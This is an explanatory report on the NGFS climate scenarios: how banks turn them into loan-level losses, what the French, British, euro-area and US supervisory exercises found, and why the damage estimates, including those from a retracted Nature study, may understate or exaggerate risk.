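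For the fourth edition of the NGFS scenarios, in 2023, modellers separately estimated the damage from droughts, heatwaves, tropical cyclones and river floods at each level of warming. They entered it into NiGEM as lost harvests, less productive workers and damaged buildings. Adding these losses to those from the Phase V damage function may count some of them twice, because that function's wider set of weather measures already captures part of the same events.

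### From the economy to a single loan

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a cement maker. NiGEM projects output for the country as a whole, but cement works emit far more carbon than most businesses, so the bank needs a way to divide the national loss of output between industries.

The Dutch central bank devised a simple method, which Slovakia's central bank later used with the NGFS scenarios. It scores each industry by dividing the emissions behind its products, including its suppliers' emissions, by the value the industry adds, then scales the scores so that the economy's average is 1. If the economy's output falls 2% below the baseline and cement has a score of 5, a cement maker's revenue falls by 10%. The Banque de France instead built a model of trade between industries to trace how a carbon tax on one raises costs for its customers.

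The bank must also estimate how much of the carbon price the cement maker can pass on to its customers. If the company emits a million tonnes a year and the price is $100 a tonne, it owes $100 million. It loses $10 million of profit if it recovers 90% of this through higher prices, and $40 million if it recovers only 60%, before counting any lost sales. In Japan's first pilot exercise, banks tended to assume that companies could pass on the cost quickly and fully. For the second, in 2025, the Bank of Japan and the Financial Services Agency reduced the pass-through rates that banks had assumed, by 30% in the first year and by less in the next three.

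The bank's credit model turns lower profits into a probability of default. Say it rises from 1% a year to 3%, and that the bank would lose 40% of the loan in a default, after selling whatever the borrower had pledged. The expected loss in a year is the probability of default, times the share lost, times the size of the loan:

Without the carbon price: 0.01 × 0.40 × $100 million = $0.4 million

With the carbon price: 0.03 × 0.40 × $100 million = $1.2 million

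To cover the difference, the bank would have to charge the cement maker an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest. It might also lend less or ask for more security.

The extra $0.8 million comes entirely from the assumed carbon price, because the cement maker's emissions do the same harm to other people in both calculations.

Carbon prices may be a poor guide to which borrowers are in danger. In a contribution to NGFS's guide, the data company Bloomberg notes that only about a quarter of the world's carbon emissions carry a price. It argues that the greater threat to most companies is losing customers to cleaner products, as makers of petrol cars are losing them to electric cars. Low-carbon cement is still expensive, so a cement maker may face less danger than its emissions suggest. A bank that looked only at emissions could raise the interest rate for the wrong borrower.

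### When the scenario outlasts the loan

A five-year loan made today will be repaid long before a carbon price peaks in 2050, so the bank has to assume what it will own by then.

Under a static balance sheet, the bank keeps the same mix of loans throughout. This shows how exposed it is now, but it's unrealistic over thirty years, since the bank would go on lending to the cement maker even as the company's finances worsened. Under a dynamic balance sheet, the bank can change its lending as the scenario unfolds. It can report a small loss by assuming it will stop lending to cement makers in 2035. One bank might manage this, but if every bank planned to do it, the cement makers would run out of credit and default sooner. NGFS advises supervisors to check that the banks' plans remain realistic when added together.

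New Zealand's central bank had banks keep their balance sheets mostly unchanged in an exercise that ran from 2023 to 2050, and asked them to describe separately what they might do in response. France's financial supervisor, ACPR, let insurers change their investments every five years in its long scenarios. It then struggled to tell how much of a change in an insurer's assets came from the scenario and how much from the insurer's own decisions. It concluded that future exercises should also collect data on what insurers buy and sell during the scenario.

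### The short-term scenarios of 2025

The NGFS avoided part of this problem in 2025 by publishing scenarios that end in 2030. They fit the three to five years over which most financial firms plan, and they contain sharper shocks:

- In Highway to Paris, countries raise carbon prices gradually and together, and spend the revenue on green investment.
- In Sudden Wake-Up Call, opinion about climate change shifts abruptly in 2027, carbon prices jump and investors sell the shares of polluting companies.
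- In Disasters and Policy Stagnation, governments do nothing new, and a series of droughts, heatwaves, fires, storms and floods strikes in 2026 and 2027.
- In Diverging Realities, rich countries cut their emissions while disasters hit the rest of the world and interrupt the supply of raw materials that the rich countries need.

The NGFS also built a different chain of models for them. A model called GEM-E3 first calculates output in more than 50 industries and 46 regions. EIRIN uses those figures to estimate inflation and how central banks would respond. CLIMACRED then estimates default probabilities and the cost of borrowing for each industry, and the modellers put the borrowing costs into GEM-E3 and run it again.

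This last step captures some second-round effects, which are further losses that occur when firms react to the first ones. If lenders charge cement makers more, the cement makers invest and produce less, which hurts their suppliers. The long-term chain doesn't include this feedback. The short-term scenarios also give banks a default probability for each industry, which users of the long-term set have to work out themselves.

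But a scenario that ends in 2030 cannot show how that decade's emissions affect the climate later. To keep the danger within the bank's planning horizon, it omits most of the gradual warming that had worried Carney in 2015.

### How supervisors adapt the scenarios

In November 2025 the NGFS published a new edition of its 2020 guide for supervisors. Much of the new material covers how to change the scenarios, because supervisors had found that the standard set did not always fit their questions. The Bank of Mexico wanted to know what would happen if Mexico alone failed to adopt a net zero policy, so it removed the limits on Mexican emissions in the GCAM model and kept those on the rest of the world. In the early results, Mexico's total greenhouse gas emissions rose above their level in the Current Policies scenario, because other countries had taxed methane and cattle and dairy production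 had moved to Mexico.

European authorities combined an NGFS scenario with the recession from the EU's 2023 bank stress test to see how banks would cope with both at once. They also assumed that investors would suddenly withdraw from polluting industries in 2026.

Such changes can make a scenario more severe or more relevant, but can also make it inconsistent. If a supervisor doubles the carbon price and changes nothing else, companies in the scenario will pay far more for carbon but still burn the same amount of coal. The Bank of Mexico avoided this by rerunning the model, which takes more time and expertise than changing a number in a spreadsheet.

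The NGFS revises the long-term scenarios every two years. Hayez and colleagues wrote that the sixth edition would come out in 2026, with new estimates of physical damage and updates for climate policy and recent geopolitical events. By late October, it had not appeared on the NGFS's list of publications. In July, the NGFS made improving both sets of scenarios one of its three priorities for 2026 and 2027.

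### What the builders could lean on

The NGFS could publish its first scenarios three years after its founding because much of the work already existed. Researchers had built a large collection of energy and emissions scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The NGFS hired some of the institutes involved and began by selecting from their existing scenarios. The background projections of population and economic output were already standard among climate researchers, and the IPCC had used the MAGICC climate model to estimate warming.

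Those researchers also keep updating the science. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) sets out the emissions scenarios for the next round of coordinated climate modelling. The scenarios range from low to high warming, with plans to extend them as far as 2500. Central banks can use the results, though they would be unlikely to fund work on that scale themselves.

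The builders also had a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, which warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. Companies can measure their emissions in tonnes, governments can tax them, and climate models can convert them into degrees of warming. Most effects of warming depend on how hot the planet gets, not when, so researchers can estimate the damage at 2°C once and use it in every scenario that reaches 2°C. This allowed teams that had never worked together to link their models in a chain.

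AI has no obvious equivalent. Computing power is easy to count, but two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in the harm they could do, because that also depends on what their developers trained them to do, who can use them and how well their safeguards work.

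## What did banks and insurers find when they ran the climate scenarios?

In four large exercises, banks and insurers estimated that climate change would reduce their profits without threatening their survival. They had little data on their own customers, and different banks often gave very different answers about the same borrower.

France's financial supervisor, ACPR, ran the first of the four exercises in 2020 and 2021, followed by the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Federal Reserve. In 2022 the Financial Stability Board and the NGFS listed 67 climate scenario exercises in 36 jurisdictions, and Japan's authorities ran their second pilot in 2025. Supervisors most often do the calculations themselves, according to *Climate scenario analysis* (2024), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). In these four exercises the firms did the calculations,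 so supervisors could also see how much the firms knew.

| Exercise | Firms | Scenarios and horizon | Balance sheet | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2020–21 | 9 banking groups and 15 insurance groups | Three transitions and one of physical damage, over 30 years | Firms could change it | Cost of bad loans triples in seven industries |
| United Kingdom, 2021–22 | 7 banks and building societies, and the largest insurers | Early action, late action and no further action, over 30 years | Frozen at the end of 2020 | 10–15% off annual profits |
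| Euro area, 2022 | 104 banks, of which 41 estimated losses | A sudden transition over 3 years, a flood and a drought over 1 year, and three paths over 30 years | Frozen, except over 30 years | €70 billion from the short scenarios |
| United States, 2023–24 | 6 banks | A hurricane and a second disaster over 1 year, and two climate policies over 10 years | Frozen at the end of 2022 | Chance of default on corporate loans 0.3 points higher under net zero |

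### Why supervisors called the losses manageable

In the British exercise, climate losses would have cut the firms' annual profits by an average of 10% to 15%, according to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022). A bank that normally earned £5 billion a year would still earn at least £4.25 billion. Its income would cover the losses, so they would barely reduce its capital.

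The banks lost most in the late-action scenario, in which governments wait a decade, then raise carbon prices steeply and set off a short recession. Their loan losses more than doubled, rising by about £110 billion over thirty years. About 40% of this increase came in the first five years of the transition, at nearly £9 billion a year, compared with less than £3 billion a year over the other twenty-five. A long-run average therefore obscures the early years, when a second shock would do the most harm.

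ACPR's *A first assessment of financial risks stemming from climate change* (2021) calls the exposure of French banks and insurers "moderate". In the scenarios, the cost of risk (roughly what a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad) tripled in seven industries, including mining and oil refining. The banks had lent relatively little to these industries, which limited the damage. For comparison, the cost of risk across French banks as a whole doubled in 2020, during the pandemic.

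The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) puts the combined losses from the sudden transition, the flood and the drought at about €70 billion for 41 euro-area banks. The regular stress test a year earlier projected almost €400 billion of losses at 50 banks, according to Sustainable Investor. Alvarez & Marsal's *ECB Climate Stress Test 2022 Results* (2022), a consultancy's summary, puts the loan losses in the regular test at €308 billion.

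The comparison is rough because the climate scenarios included no recession and covered only about a third of the banks' exposures. The ECB warned that the €70 billion figure significantly understated the risk. If the other two-thirds of exposures had lost money at the same rate, the total would have been about €210 billion, still about half the loss in the regular test.

The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) gives changes in the probability of default but no losses in dollars. Over ten years, the average corporate loan was 0.3 percentage points more likely to default each year under the NGFS's Net Zero 2050 scenario than under Current Policies. For commercial property loans the difference was about 1 point. If a bank lost 40% of a loan in a default, as in the cement maker's case, the extra expected loss would be:

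Corporate loans: 0.003 × 0.40 × $100 = $0.12 a year for every $100 lent

Commercial property: 0.01 × 0.40 × $100 = $0.40 a year for every $100 lent

A bank could cover either amount with a small rise in its interest rate.

The American hurricane scenario had an even smaller effect on average. In the worst version, no losses were insured, and the storm was so destructive that the chance of an equal or larger loss in any year was 1 in 200. This raised the average probability of default by 0.1 percentage points on home loans in the Northeast and by 0.4 points on commercial property loans there. Each bank then chose a disaster and another region that mattered more to its own business, and the increases were 1.1 points for home loans and 2.6 points for commercial property loans. Using the same hurricane for every bank made their results easier to compare but left out the places where they had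 most to lose.

A small share of loans fared much worse than average. In the most severe version of the disasters the banks chose, the probability of default rose by more than 5 percentage points for about 9% of commercial property loans.

### Losses that firms would pass on

The losses looked manageable partly because customers would bear many of them. In the British scenario with no further climate action, life insurers' investments lost about 15% of their value, or £200 billion. The Bank of England estimated that policyholders and other features of the insurers' balance sheets would absorb around 90% of this, leaving about £20 billion for shareholders.

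Home insurers can respond even faster, because they usually sell one-year policies. In the same scenario, their average annual losses in Britain rose by about 50%. They expected to raise premiums or withdraw cover, and about 7% of the households they insured might have had to go without cover. French insurers estimated that the cost of claims would rise five- or six-fold in some parts of the country by 2050. Premiums would have to rise by 130% to 200% over thirty years, and the insurers told ACPR that this could fully offset the extra claims.

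Most British banks assumed that insurance would pay for part of the physical damage to their corporate customers. A single bank can reasonably assume this, but insurers were planning to charge more or offer less cover in the same scenario. A supervisor that questions banks and insurers together can notice when one is relying on protection that the other intends to withdraw.

These exercises were meant to measure the firms' own losses, but much of the harm still fell on other people. An insurer that can reset its premiums every year has good reason to forecast floods accurately but much less reason to prevent them.

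The Bank of England also tested a scenario in which companies were held liable for harm to others. It gave insurers seven hypothetical lawsuits, including claims against a company for directly contributing to climate change, for misleading green advertising and for financing polluters. The insurers estimated which of their policies would pay out if the claimants won. Policies that protect company directors from claims against them personally were the most likely to pay out. These policies often provide more than £100 million of cover for a large global company, but several insurers share each policy, and each insurer typically covers between £2 million and £7.5 million. Many of the insurers had never tried to add up such risks across their products.

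### What the firms didn't know

Many French banks did not know exactly where their borrowers' buildings were, and only two institutions could estimate how a loss of insurance cover would affect their loans. American banks often lacked details such as a building's age, materials and insurance, and mostly used regional or national averages from outside vendors.

Banks also lacked data on emissions and energy use. In the euro area, 65% of banks had to estimate some buildings' energy ratings, often from the year of construction or energy costs. Banks reported very different emissions for the same companies, particularly emissions from suppliers and from customers' use of the products. An error in a borrower's emissions leads to an error in the estimate of how much a carbon price would cost it.

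Few British banks had built their own climate models, and many depended on a small number of vendors. The Federal Reserve reported that American banks struggled to check vendors' models because vendors kept the workings secret and there was little past data to test the models against. British insurers that found weaknesses in a vendor's model and adjusted for them typically reported much larger losses. The Bank of England's staff calculated that the increase in annual insurance losses in Britain could be up to four times the figure insurers had submitted.

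Around 59% of the 104 euro-area banks the ECB tested had no framework for climate stress testing at the end of 2021. The ECB asked only the 41 more advanced banks for loss estimates, but about a tenth of those included no climate variables and just fed the scenario's general economic figures into their ordinary credit models. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the ECB rated one bank green on its overall scorecard, 36 yellow, 53 amber and 14 red.

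Weak models produced similar results for different scenarios. In the ECB's three 30-year scenarios, projected loan losses stayed between about 0.15% and 0.2% of loans in every decade, whether governments acted early, late or not at all. For the French firms, the scenarios themselves were too similar. ACPR had added a sudden transition to the two NGFS scenarios for this reason, but participants still found little difference between the scenarios.

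### Different answers about the same borrower

Some large companies borrow from several banks, so supervisors could compare the banks' estimates for the same customer. In Britain, the highest estimated loss rate for a customer was on average about ten times the lowest. In the United States, banks' estimates of the transition's effect differed by more than 1 percentage point for over 20% of the loans to shared borrowers, and by more than 5 points for almost 6%.

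Some disagreement is legitimate, because one bank may hold a safer type of loan or have better reason to believe the customer's plan for cutting emissions. But when the Bank of England applied the lowest estimate any bank had given for each shared customer, losses on those customers in the early-action scenario fell to about a fifth of the submitted figure. With the highest estimates, they rose to 2.3 times that figure.

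The Federal Reserve can partly remedy this in a recession test by applying one model to every bank. But it had no climate model of its own for the pilot and did not make independent estimates.

### How the frozen balance sheet changed the results

The Bank of England held the banks' balance sheets fixed as of the end of 2020 for all thirty years of the scenarios. This made the results easier to interpret but probably raised the estimated losses, because real banks would change their lending.

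Freezing can also reduce losses. Suppose a bank has 100 credit card customers, of whom 10 have a 20% chance of defaulting each year and 90 have a 1% chance. In the first year it expects 2.9 defaults. If it never replaces the customers who default, most of the risky ones are gone after ten years, and the default rate among those who remain has fallen from 2.9% to about 1.2%, even though neither the economy nor the climate has improved. The Bank of England found this effect in the later years of its scenarios, especially for consumer credit.

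When the ECB let banks change their lending in its long scenarios, they cut lending to the most polluting industries furthest in the "hot house world", where governments adopt no new climate policies. Their lending to electricity and energy suppliers ended up about 50% lower there than in the orderly transition. As a result, estimated losses on the seven most polluting industries were lower in the hot house world than in the disorderly transition, and for some of these industries they were even lower than in the orderly one. A bank that left the exposed companies early enough could therefore report that more warming made its lending safer.

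Over a single year the choice matters much less, because a bank has little time to change its loans before the hurricane arrives.

### How well the exercises measured risk and built skills

The total losses are the least reliable results. The ECB advised readers to treat its 30-year figures as a "qualitative yardstick for the direction of travel". Its measures of exposure should also be read carefully. More than 60% of banks' interest income from companies came from the 22 highest-emitting industries, but those industries produce about 54% of the EU's economic output.

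The exercises were better at showing where losses would fall. In the transition scenarios, British banks projected that they would lose 35% of what they had lent to mining, manufacturing, transport and trade over thirty years, more than twice the rate for all companies. In the scenario with no further climate action, nearly half of the mortgage losses came from a tenth of postcode districts. A bank can use these results to decide which customers to question first, even if it doubts the projected total.

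British banks also lost 30% more under late action than under early action, and the euro-area results favoured early action too. This is weaker evidence for acting early than it appears, because the NGFS had built some of the advantage of an orderly transition into the scenarios.

The evidence that firms improved their skills is stronger. An ECB report in November 2021 found that only about 25% of banks had tried a climate stress test or similar analysis. By the end of that year, about 41% said they had a framework for climate stress tests. The two surveys asked different questions, but the ECB thought preparing for its exercise might have pushed many banks to act. Some British banks sent surveys to their largest customers and had credit experts review their models' results.

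Only 19% of the euro-area banks with a framework, or about 8 of all 104 banks, used it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The American banks told the Federal Reserve that the estimates varied too much to fit easily into ordinary tools such as a limit on lending to one industry.

### No pass mark and no effect on capital

None of the four exercises had a pass mark, although the ECB called its own a stress test. The French results did not affect required capital or lead to any specific follow-up action (Insurance Journal, 2021). The ECB used its findings in its yearly review of each bank, but only to judge the quality of the bank's risk management. It also gave each bank its own assessment and a comparison with its peers.

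The climate exercises gave firms freedom that helped them learn. The Bank of England deliberately let them choose different methods, and the Federal Reserve let banks use models they had not fully validated. A bank could also report a large loss without having to raise money or cut its dividend.

It also meant that a bank could submit a low estimate without consequence. Supervisors can adjust a bank's figures in the regular European tests, but the ECB made no such adjustments here. The Bank of England published its staff's corrections alongside the banks' figures. In the scenario with no further climate action, filling gaps in the banks' models raised estimated losses on corporate loans by 40%. This brought total bank losses to about the level of the late-action scenario, so the banks' own figures had understated the losses from inaction.

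The Bank of England left open whether capital rules should eventually cover the financial effects of climate change, and said exercises like this one could inform the decision. Like Carney in 2015, it rejected using capital rules to reduce emissions. The 2022 estimates would have been a poor basis for a capital requirement, because if two banks had lent to the same company, the one with the more optimistic model would have needed less capital.

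## Why did the climate scenarios understate extreme losses?

Researchers built the models behind the climate scenarios to compare climate policies, such as different routes to a temperature target, not to find out what could ruin a bank. Baer, Gasparini and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a framework for assessing and using current climate risk scenarios*, argue that the models therefore leave out sudden shocks and losses that spread between firms. They judge that the official scenarios probably lie near the lower end of the plausible range of risk.

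Other critics think the scenarios exaggerate losses, and the retraction of a study in 2025 gave them a strong example. The NGFS had relied largely on that study when it roughly tripled its estimates of physical damage in 2024.

### Disasters and tipping points

The NGFS's damage function omits extremes that have not happened yet. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that it also omits sea-level rise and harm that has no market price. It leaves out future adaptation too, such as new sea walls, which would reduce losses.

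The estimates for individual disasters are also narrow. The cyclone estimate counts damage from wind but not from heavy rain. The flood estimate covers rivers but not coasts, values property at 2005 levels, and gives only the average damage per year. If a flood that costs $100 billion happens once in a hundred years, the average is $1 billion a year, and a bank that sees only the average never has to consider a $100 billion loss.

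A larger omission is tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Schleussner, Hoegner and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points in the Earth System in the context of the NGFS*, give these best estimates, with the range in brackets:

| Part of the climate system | Lasting warming that could tip it | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|
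| Tropical coral reefs | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5) | 10 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) |

The Atlantic circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse could cool parts of western Europe by up to 10°C, at more than 3°C a decade. A smooth damage function can't represent such an abrupt change. For example, if the percentage of output lost is the square of the warming in °C, the loss rises from 15.2% at 3.9°C to 16.8% at 4.1°C, even if the circulation collapses between those two temperatures.

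Schleussner and colleagues defend leaving tipping points out of the scenarios for now. Most of the damage from tipping points would come after 2100, when the scenarios end, and its timing is very uncertain. They expect the worst economic losses up to mid-century to come from high warming and regional weather extremes. They also report the view that too much attention to tipping points can distract people from dangers scientists understand better.

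This is a good reason to leave out the ice sheets, but a weaker one for leaving out the faster changes. Schleussner and colleagues themselves suggest modelling the loss of coral reefs and the decline of the Amazon. They also cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. A forecast could leave out a collapse on that basis, but a stress test is meant to include events that probably won't happen.

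British actuaries made a similar complaint in July 2023, when Trust, Joshi and colleagues (2023) warned financial firms in *The Emperor’s New Climate Scenarios* about the limits of commonly used scenarios. The University of Exeter's summary of the report, *Climate scenario models in financial services significantly underestimate climate risk*, gives sea-level rise and heat stress as examples of severe effects that the models excluded. The NGFS's 2023 edition included heatwaves, but sea-level rise is still missing.

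### Growth that never stops

The scenarios subtract climate damage from a world economy that keeps growing regardless. In the background projection, annual output rises from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050. The largest loss that NGFS (2024) gives for 2050 is about 15%, in the Current Policies scenario:

281 × (1 − 0.15) = $239 trillion

The economy in 2050 is still more than twice as large as in 2015. Its average growth over those 35 years falls from about 2.7% a year to 2.2%, which would cause few borrowers to default. The Federal Reserve's recession scenarios cause large losses because output shrinks and people lose their jobs.

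Far larger damage would not change this. The study that its authors later retracted projected a loss of 62% by 2100, when background output reaches $641 trillion:

641 × (1 − 0.62) = $244 trillion

That is about $25,000 for each of 9.8 billion people, compared with $15,000 in 2015. A reader could conclude that people in a ruined climate would be considerably richer than people today.

A bank can't use a scenario that assumes economic growth to estimate what it would lose if warming ended that growth. The assumption may well be right, since technology could keep improving, and any projection to 2100 has to assume something.

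### Markets that settle down

The integrated assessment models calculate a cheap or efficient route to a target, so supply and demand stay in balance along the way. Their energy prices follow the long-run cost of extracting fuel and leave out short-term market swings. The models can therefore miss the energy shortages and price jumps that Baer and colleagues say could occur if countries close fossil fuel plants faster than they build clean ones.

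The effect can be large for particular lenders. According to Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies fossil fuel investment, oil prices rise in every NGFS scenario, even those where people use much less oil. Its head of oil and gas, Mike Coffin, called this very surprising, because he would expect prices to fall with demand. If he is right, banks that lend to oil producers would lose more in a fast transition than they do in the scenarios.

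The long-term scenarios also leave out second-round effects. Suppose ten banks each own oil company bonds worth 100, and a scenario cuts the price to 90. Each bank reports a loss of 10. But if all ten then try to sell, the price might drop to 80 and each would lose 20. A scenario that stops at the first price drop misses half of that loss, and a single bank can't correct this because it doesn't know what the others will do.

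The Financial Stability Board and the NGFS acknowledged in 2022 that climate exercises might understate risks, especially extreme ones. The 2025 short-term scenarios capture some of these risks, but the long-term scenarios still leave out migration and simultaneous crises.

### A central path where a stress test needs a severe one

A stress test normally uses a scenario much worse than the expected one. But the damage figures the NGFS published for Phase V, the fifth edition of its scenarios, use middle estimates of both how much the planet warms and how much damage that warming does.

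Suppose a given policy is equally likely to lead to 2°C, 3°C or 4°C of warming, and the percentage of output lost is again the square of the warming:

At 2°C: 4%

At 3°C: 9%

At 4°C: 16%

The middle path gives a loss of 9%. The average of the three losses is higher, at 9.7%, because damage grows faster than temperature. There is also a one in three chance of losing 16%, and a supervisor who wants to know whether banks could survive should test them against that loss.

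In earlier editions, the NGFS used more adverse assumptions in some scenarios because it thought its damage function was likely to understate losses. It dropped those assumptions in Phase V, when it adopted a harsher damage function. That makes sense for a best estimate, but Baer and colleagues had already argued that the official scenarios were not stress scenarios, and the change made them even less like stress scenarios.

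### The study behind Phase V

The harsher function came from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* on 17 April 2024. All three worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which also helps build the NGFS scenarios. They divided each country into regions, about 20 on average, and allowed the effects of a change in the weather to last up to ten years. They put the cost of climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049. Their figure of 62% for 2100 was about three times similar earlier estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

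At least one of *Nature*'s reviewers had found the size of the results hard to believe, according to *Too Big to Fail* by Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of how climate research enters policy. He reports that the journal received two critiques, in May and September 2024. On 6 November, *Nature* added a public warning to the paper about its reliability.

In the same week the NGFS released Phase V, which raised the estimated loss of world output in 2050 from between 2% and 5% to between 7% and 15%, depending on the scenario. World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* defends the new function on the grounds that its estimates were near the top of the published range but not the highest, and that an exercise meant to assess risk should lean towards caution. This is a reasonable way to choose a severe scenario, but it fits badly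 with the NGFS's decision to present the results as central estimates.

In December 2024 Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a critique of the function. Most of the damage came from the delayed effects of temperature, and a change in temperature did as much harm seven years later as in the year it happened. If a warmer year takes 0.2 percentage points off growth at once and the same again in each of the next ten years, the total is 2.2 points, or eleven times the first-year effect. Hopper thought such a pattern needed much stronger statistical support. Banks had an interest in a milder function, but anyone could check his argument using the study's public data.

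*Nature* published the two earlier critiques in August 2025. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the country's figures for 1995 to 1999 mistakenly used market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 on came from another source, so recorded output jumped between 1999 and 2000, and the statistical model treated the jump as real growth that the weather might explain. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell by about two-thirds, to roughly the level of earlier studies.

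The second critique concerned how much the data could prove. Dividing a country into 20 regions gives 20 times as many observations, but they add little if the regions rise and fall together. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, measured this using the part of each region's growth that the model left unexplained. For regions of the same country, the average correlation was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they move in step. A standard formula for averages shows what this does to the amount of information:

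20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

Twenty such regions provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. Kotz and colleagues treated them as independent and so overstated the certainty of their results. After Schötz corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically significant. The original study found that the damage from high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but after the correction the two were not distinguishable before 2100.

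### How far the estimates moved

The three PIK researchers posted a revised analysis on the day the first critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned two data sources, controlled for more complicated trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The estimated loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

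Critics still objected. Hsiang opposed changing a study's set-up in a way that preserves its answer. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored correlations between distant regions of the same economy. The researchers replied that the correlation faded with distance.

Schötz's figures for the original model support his argument. Regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart had a correlation of 0.66, almost the same as for closer regions within a country. Regions less than 1,000 km apart but in different countries had a correlation of 0.17. The correlation therefore seems to depend more on national borders than on distance, although the new controls in the revised model may have weakened this pattern.

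*Nature* and the researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. The researchers accepted full responsibility in PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) and said they would submit a new version for review.

The NGFS had warned users about the critiques in August and said the revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind but did not withdraw the physical damage estimates. It promised a new method for the next edition and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on future scenarios.

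Pielke argued in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that users should ignore the Phase V results altogether. He has a good case on physical damage, but ignoring all the results goes too far, because the short-term scenarios and most of the transition estimates do not depend on the retracted study. For physical damage, a bank could have gone back to the Phase IV estimates, which the retraction did not affect, and the NGFS could have advised it to do so.

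### Do the scenarios exaggerate?

Pielke complains more broadly that researchers and officials too readily believe large numbers. He quotes Lint Barrage, an economist at ETH Zurich, who said that some audiences seem to expect large estimates. He also notes that the retracted study's projections for 2100 assumed very high emissions, which he considers implausible. The Breakthrough Institute's *Overstating the Financial Risks of Climate Change* criticises the use of such scenarios to assess financial risk. This objection is weaker against the NGFS's own scenarios, the hottest of which reaches 3.0°C of warming by the end of the century.

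The economist John Cochrane argued in 2021 that climate change was no real threat to the financial system and that regulators were using financial risk to pursue a political aim, withdrawing money from fossil fuels. In the climate exercises, banks and insurers expected to survive, which gives his first point some support, but less than it seems to, because the models left out many of the ways a bank could fail. On his second point, the NGFS does aim, among other things, to direct money towards low-carbon investment. That gives sceptics a reason to check its numbers carefully, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong.

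The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* is the fullest reply to those who thought the retraction discredited the whole field. EDHEC, a French business school, had made its own estimates from different data, without the Uzbek error, and they had the same sign and order of magnitude as the retracted study's. The institute also praised the study for using regional data and covering more kinds of weather, and noted that such studies generally leave out tipping points, which could make the damage much larger.

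Agreement in order of magnitude is a loose standard, since losses of 8% and 19% would probably both meet it. Using different data also helps only if the method is sound, which Curtin and Burgess (2026) doubt in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*. They repeated several prominent studies and found the results fragile. The effect of temperature on an economy varies by place and as countries grow richer, and there are too few data to estimate all this variation. An economic collapse or boom in a few countries can then change the result a lot, as happened with Uzbekistan.

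Some readers took this as evidence that warming does little economic harm. Jabusch replied that it shows only the limits of the statistics. Curtin and Burgess themselves say they do not dismiss the harm from carbon emissions or the case for cutting them.

If past data can't settle the size of the damage, one alternative is to ask scientists. A report from the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker proposes a damage function based partly on expert judgment. Altiorem's summary, *Recalibrating climate risk*, gives a range of 44% to 88% of output lost at 3°C. Even the bottom of that range is about three times the NGFS's figure for 2050 under current policies. But no economy has been through 3°C of warming, so the experts have no direct evidence of its effects either.

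The two groups of critics can both be right, because a study's central estimate can be too high while the scenarios built on it still leave out the worst outcomes. In the PIK revision, the middle estimate fell by two percentage points and the bottom of the likely range fell by five, but the top rose from 29% to 31%. An investor who wants to know the most likely loss should take the lower figures seriously, but they give a supervisor no reason to worry less about whether banks could survive a bad outcome.

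### When everyone uses the same scenario

When banks share a set of scenarios, one mistake affects all of their estimates. Suppose ten banks of equal size each estimate their climate losses with their own methods, and each estimate is typically 30% too high or too low. Some of the errors cancel out, so the total is typically wrong by only about 9.5%. If all ten banks use the same damage function and it understates losses by 30%, the total is also 30% too low, and comparing the banks won't reveal the error.

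Many supervisors relied on the same NGFS scenarios. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada as users of the second edition, Singapore's authority as a user of the third, and the authorities of Hong Kong and Japan as users of the fourth. These exercises predated the retracted function, but those that used the same edition shared that edition's omissions. Pielke reports that the retracted study was also used outside the NGFS, by the World Bank, the OECD and the official budget forecasters of the United States and Britain.

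The NGFS's first edition used three damage functions. The NGFS later cut these to one because the climate projections and the choice of integrated assessment model already added so much uncertainty. If it had kept all three, the retraction would have removed only one of the estimates, and users would have seen all along how far researchers disagreed.

Outsiders can check a shared public scenario, which is an advantage over private models. Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code, and Hopper estimated that removing Uzbekistan and rerunning the model would take about a day. But the NGFS adopted the function without catching the error, and it did not suspend the estimates in response to the public warning from *Nature*.

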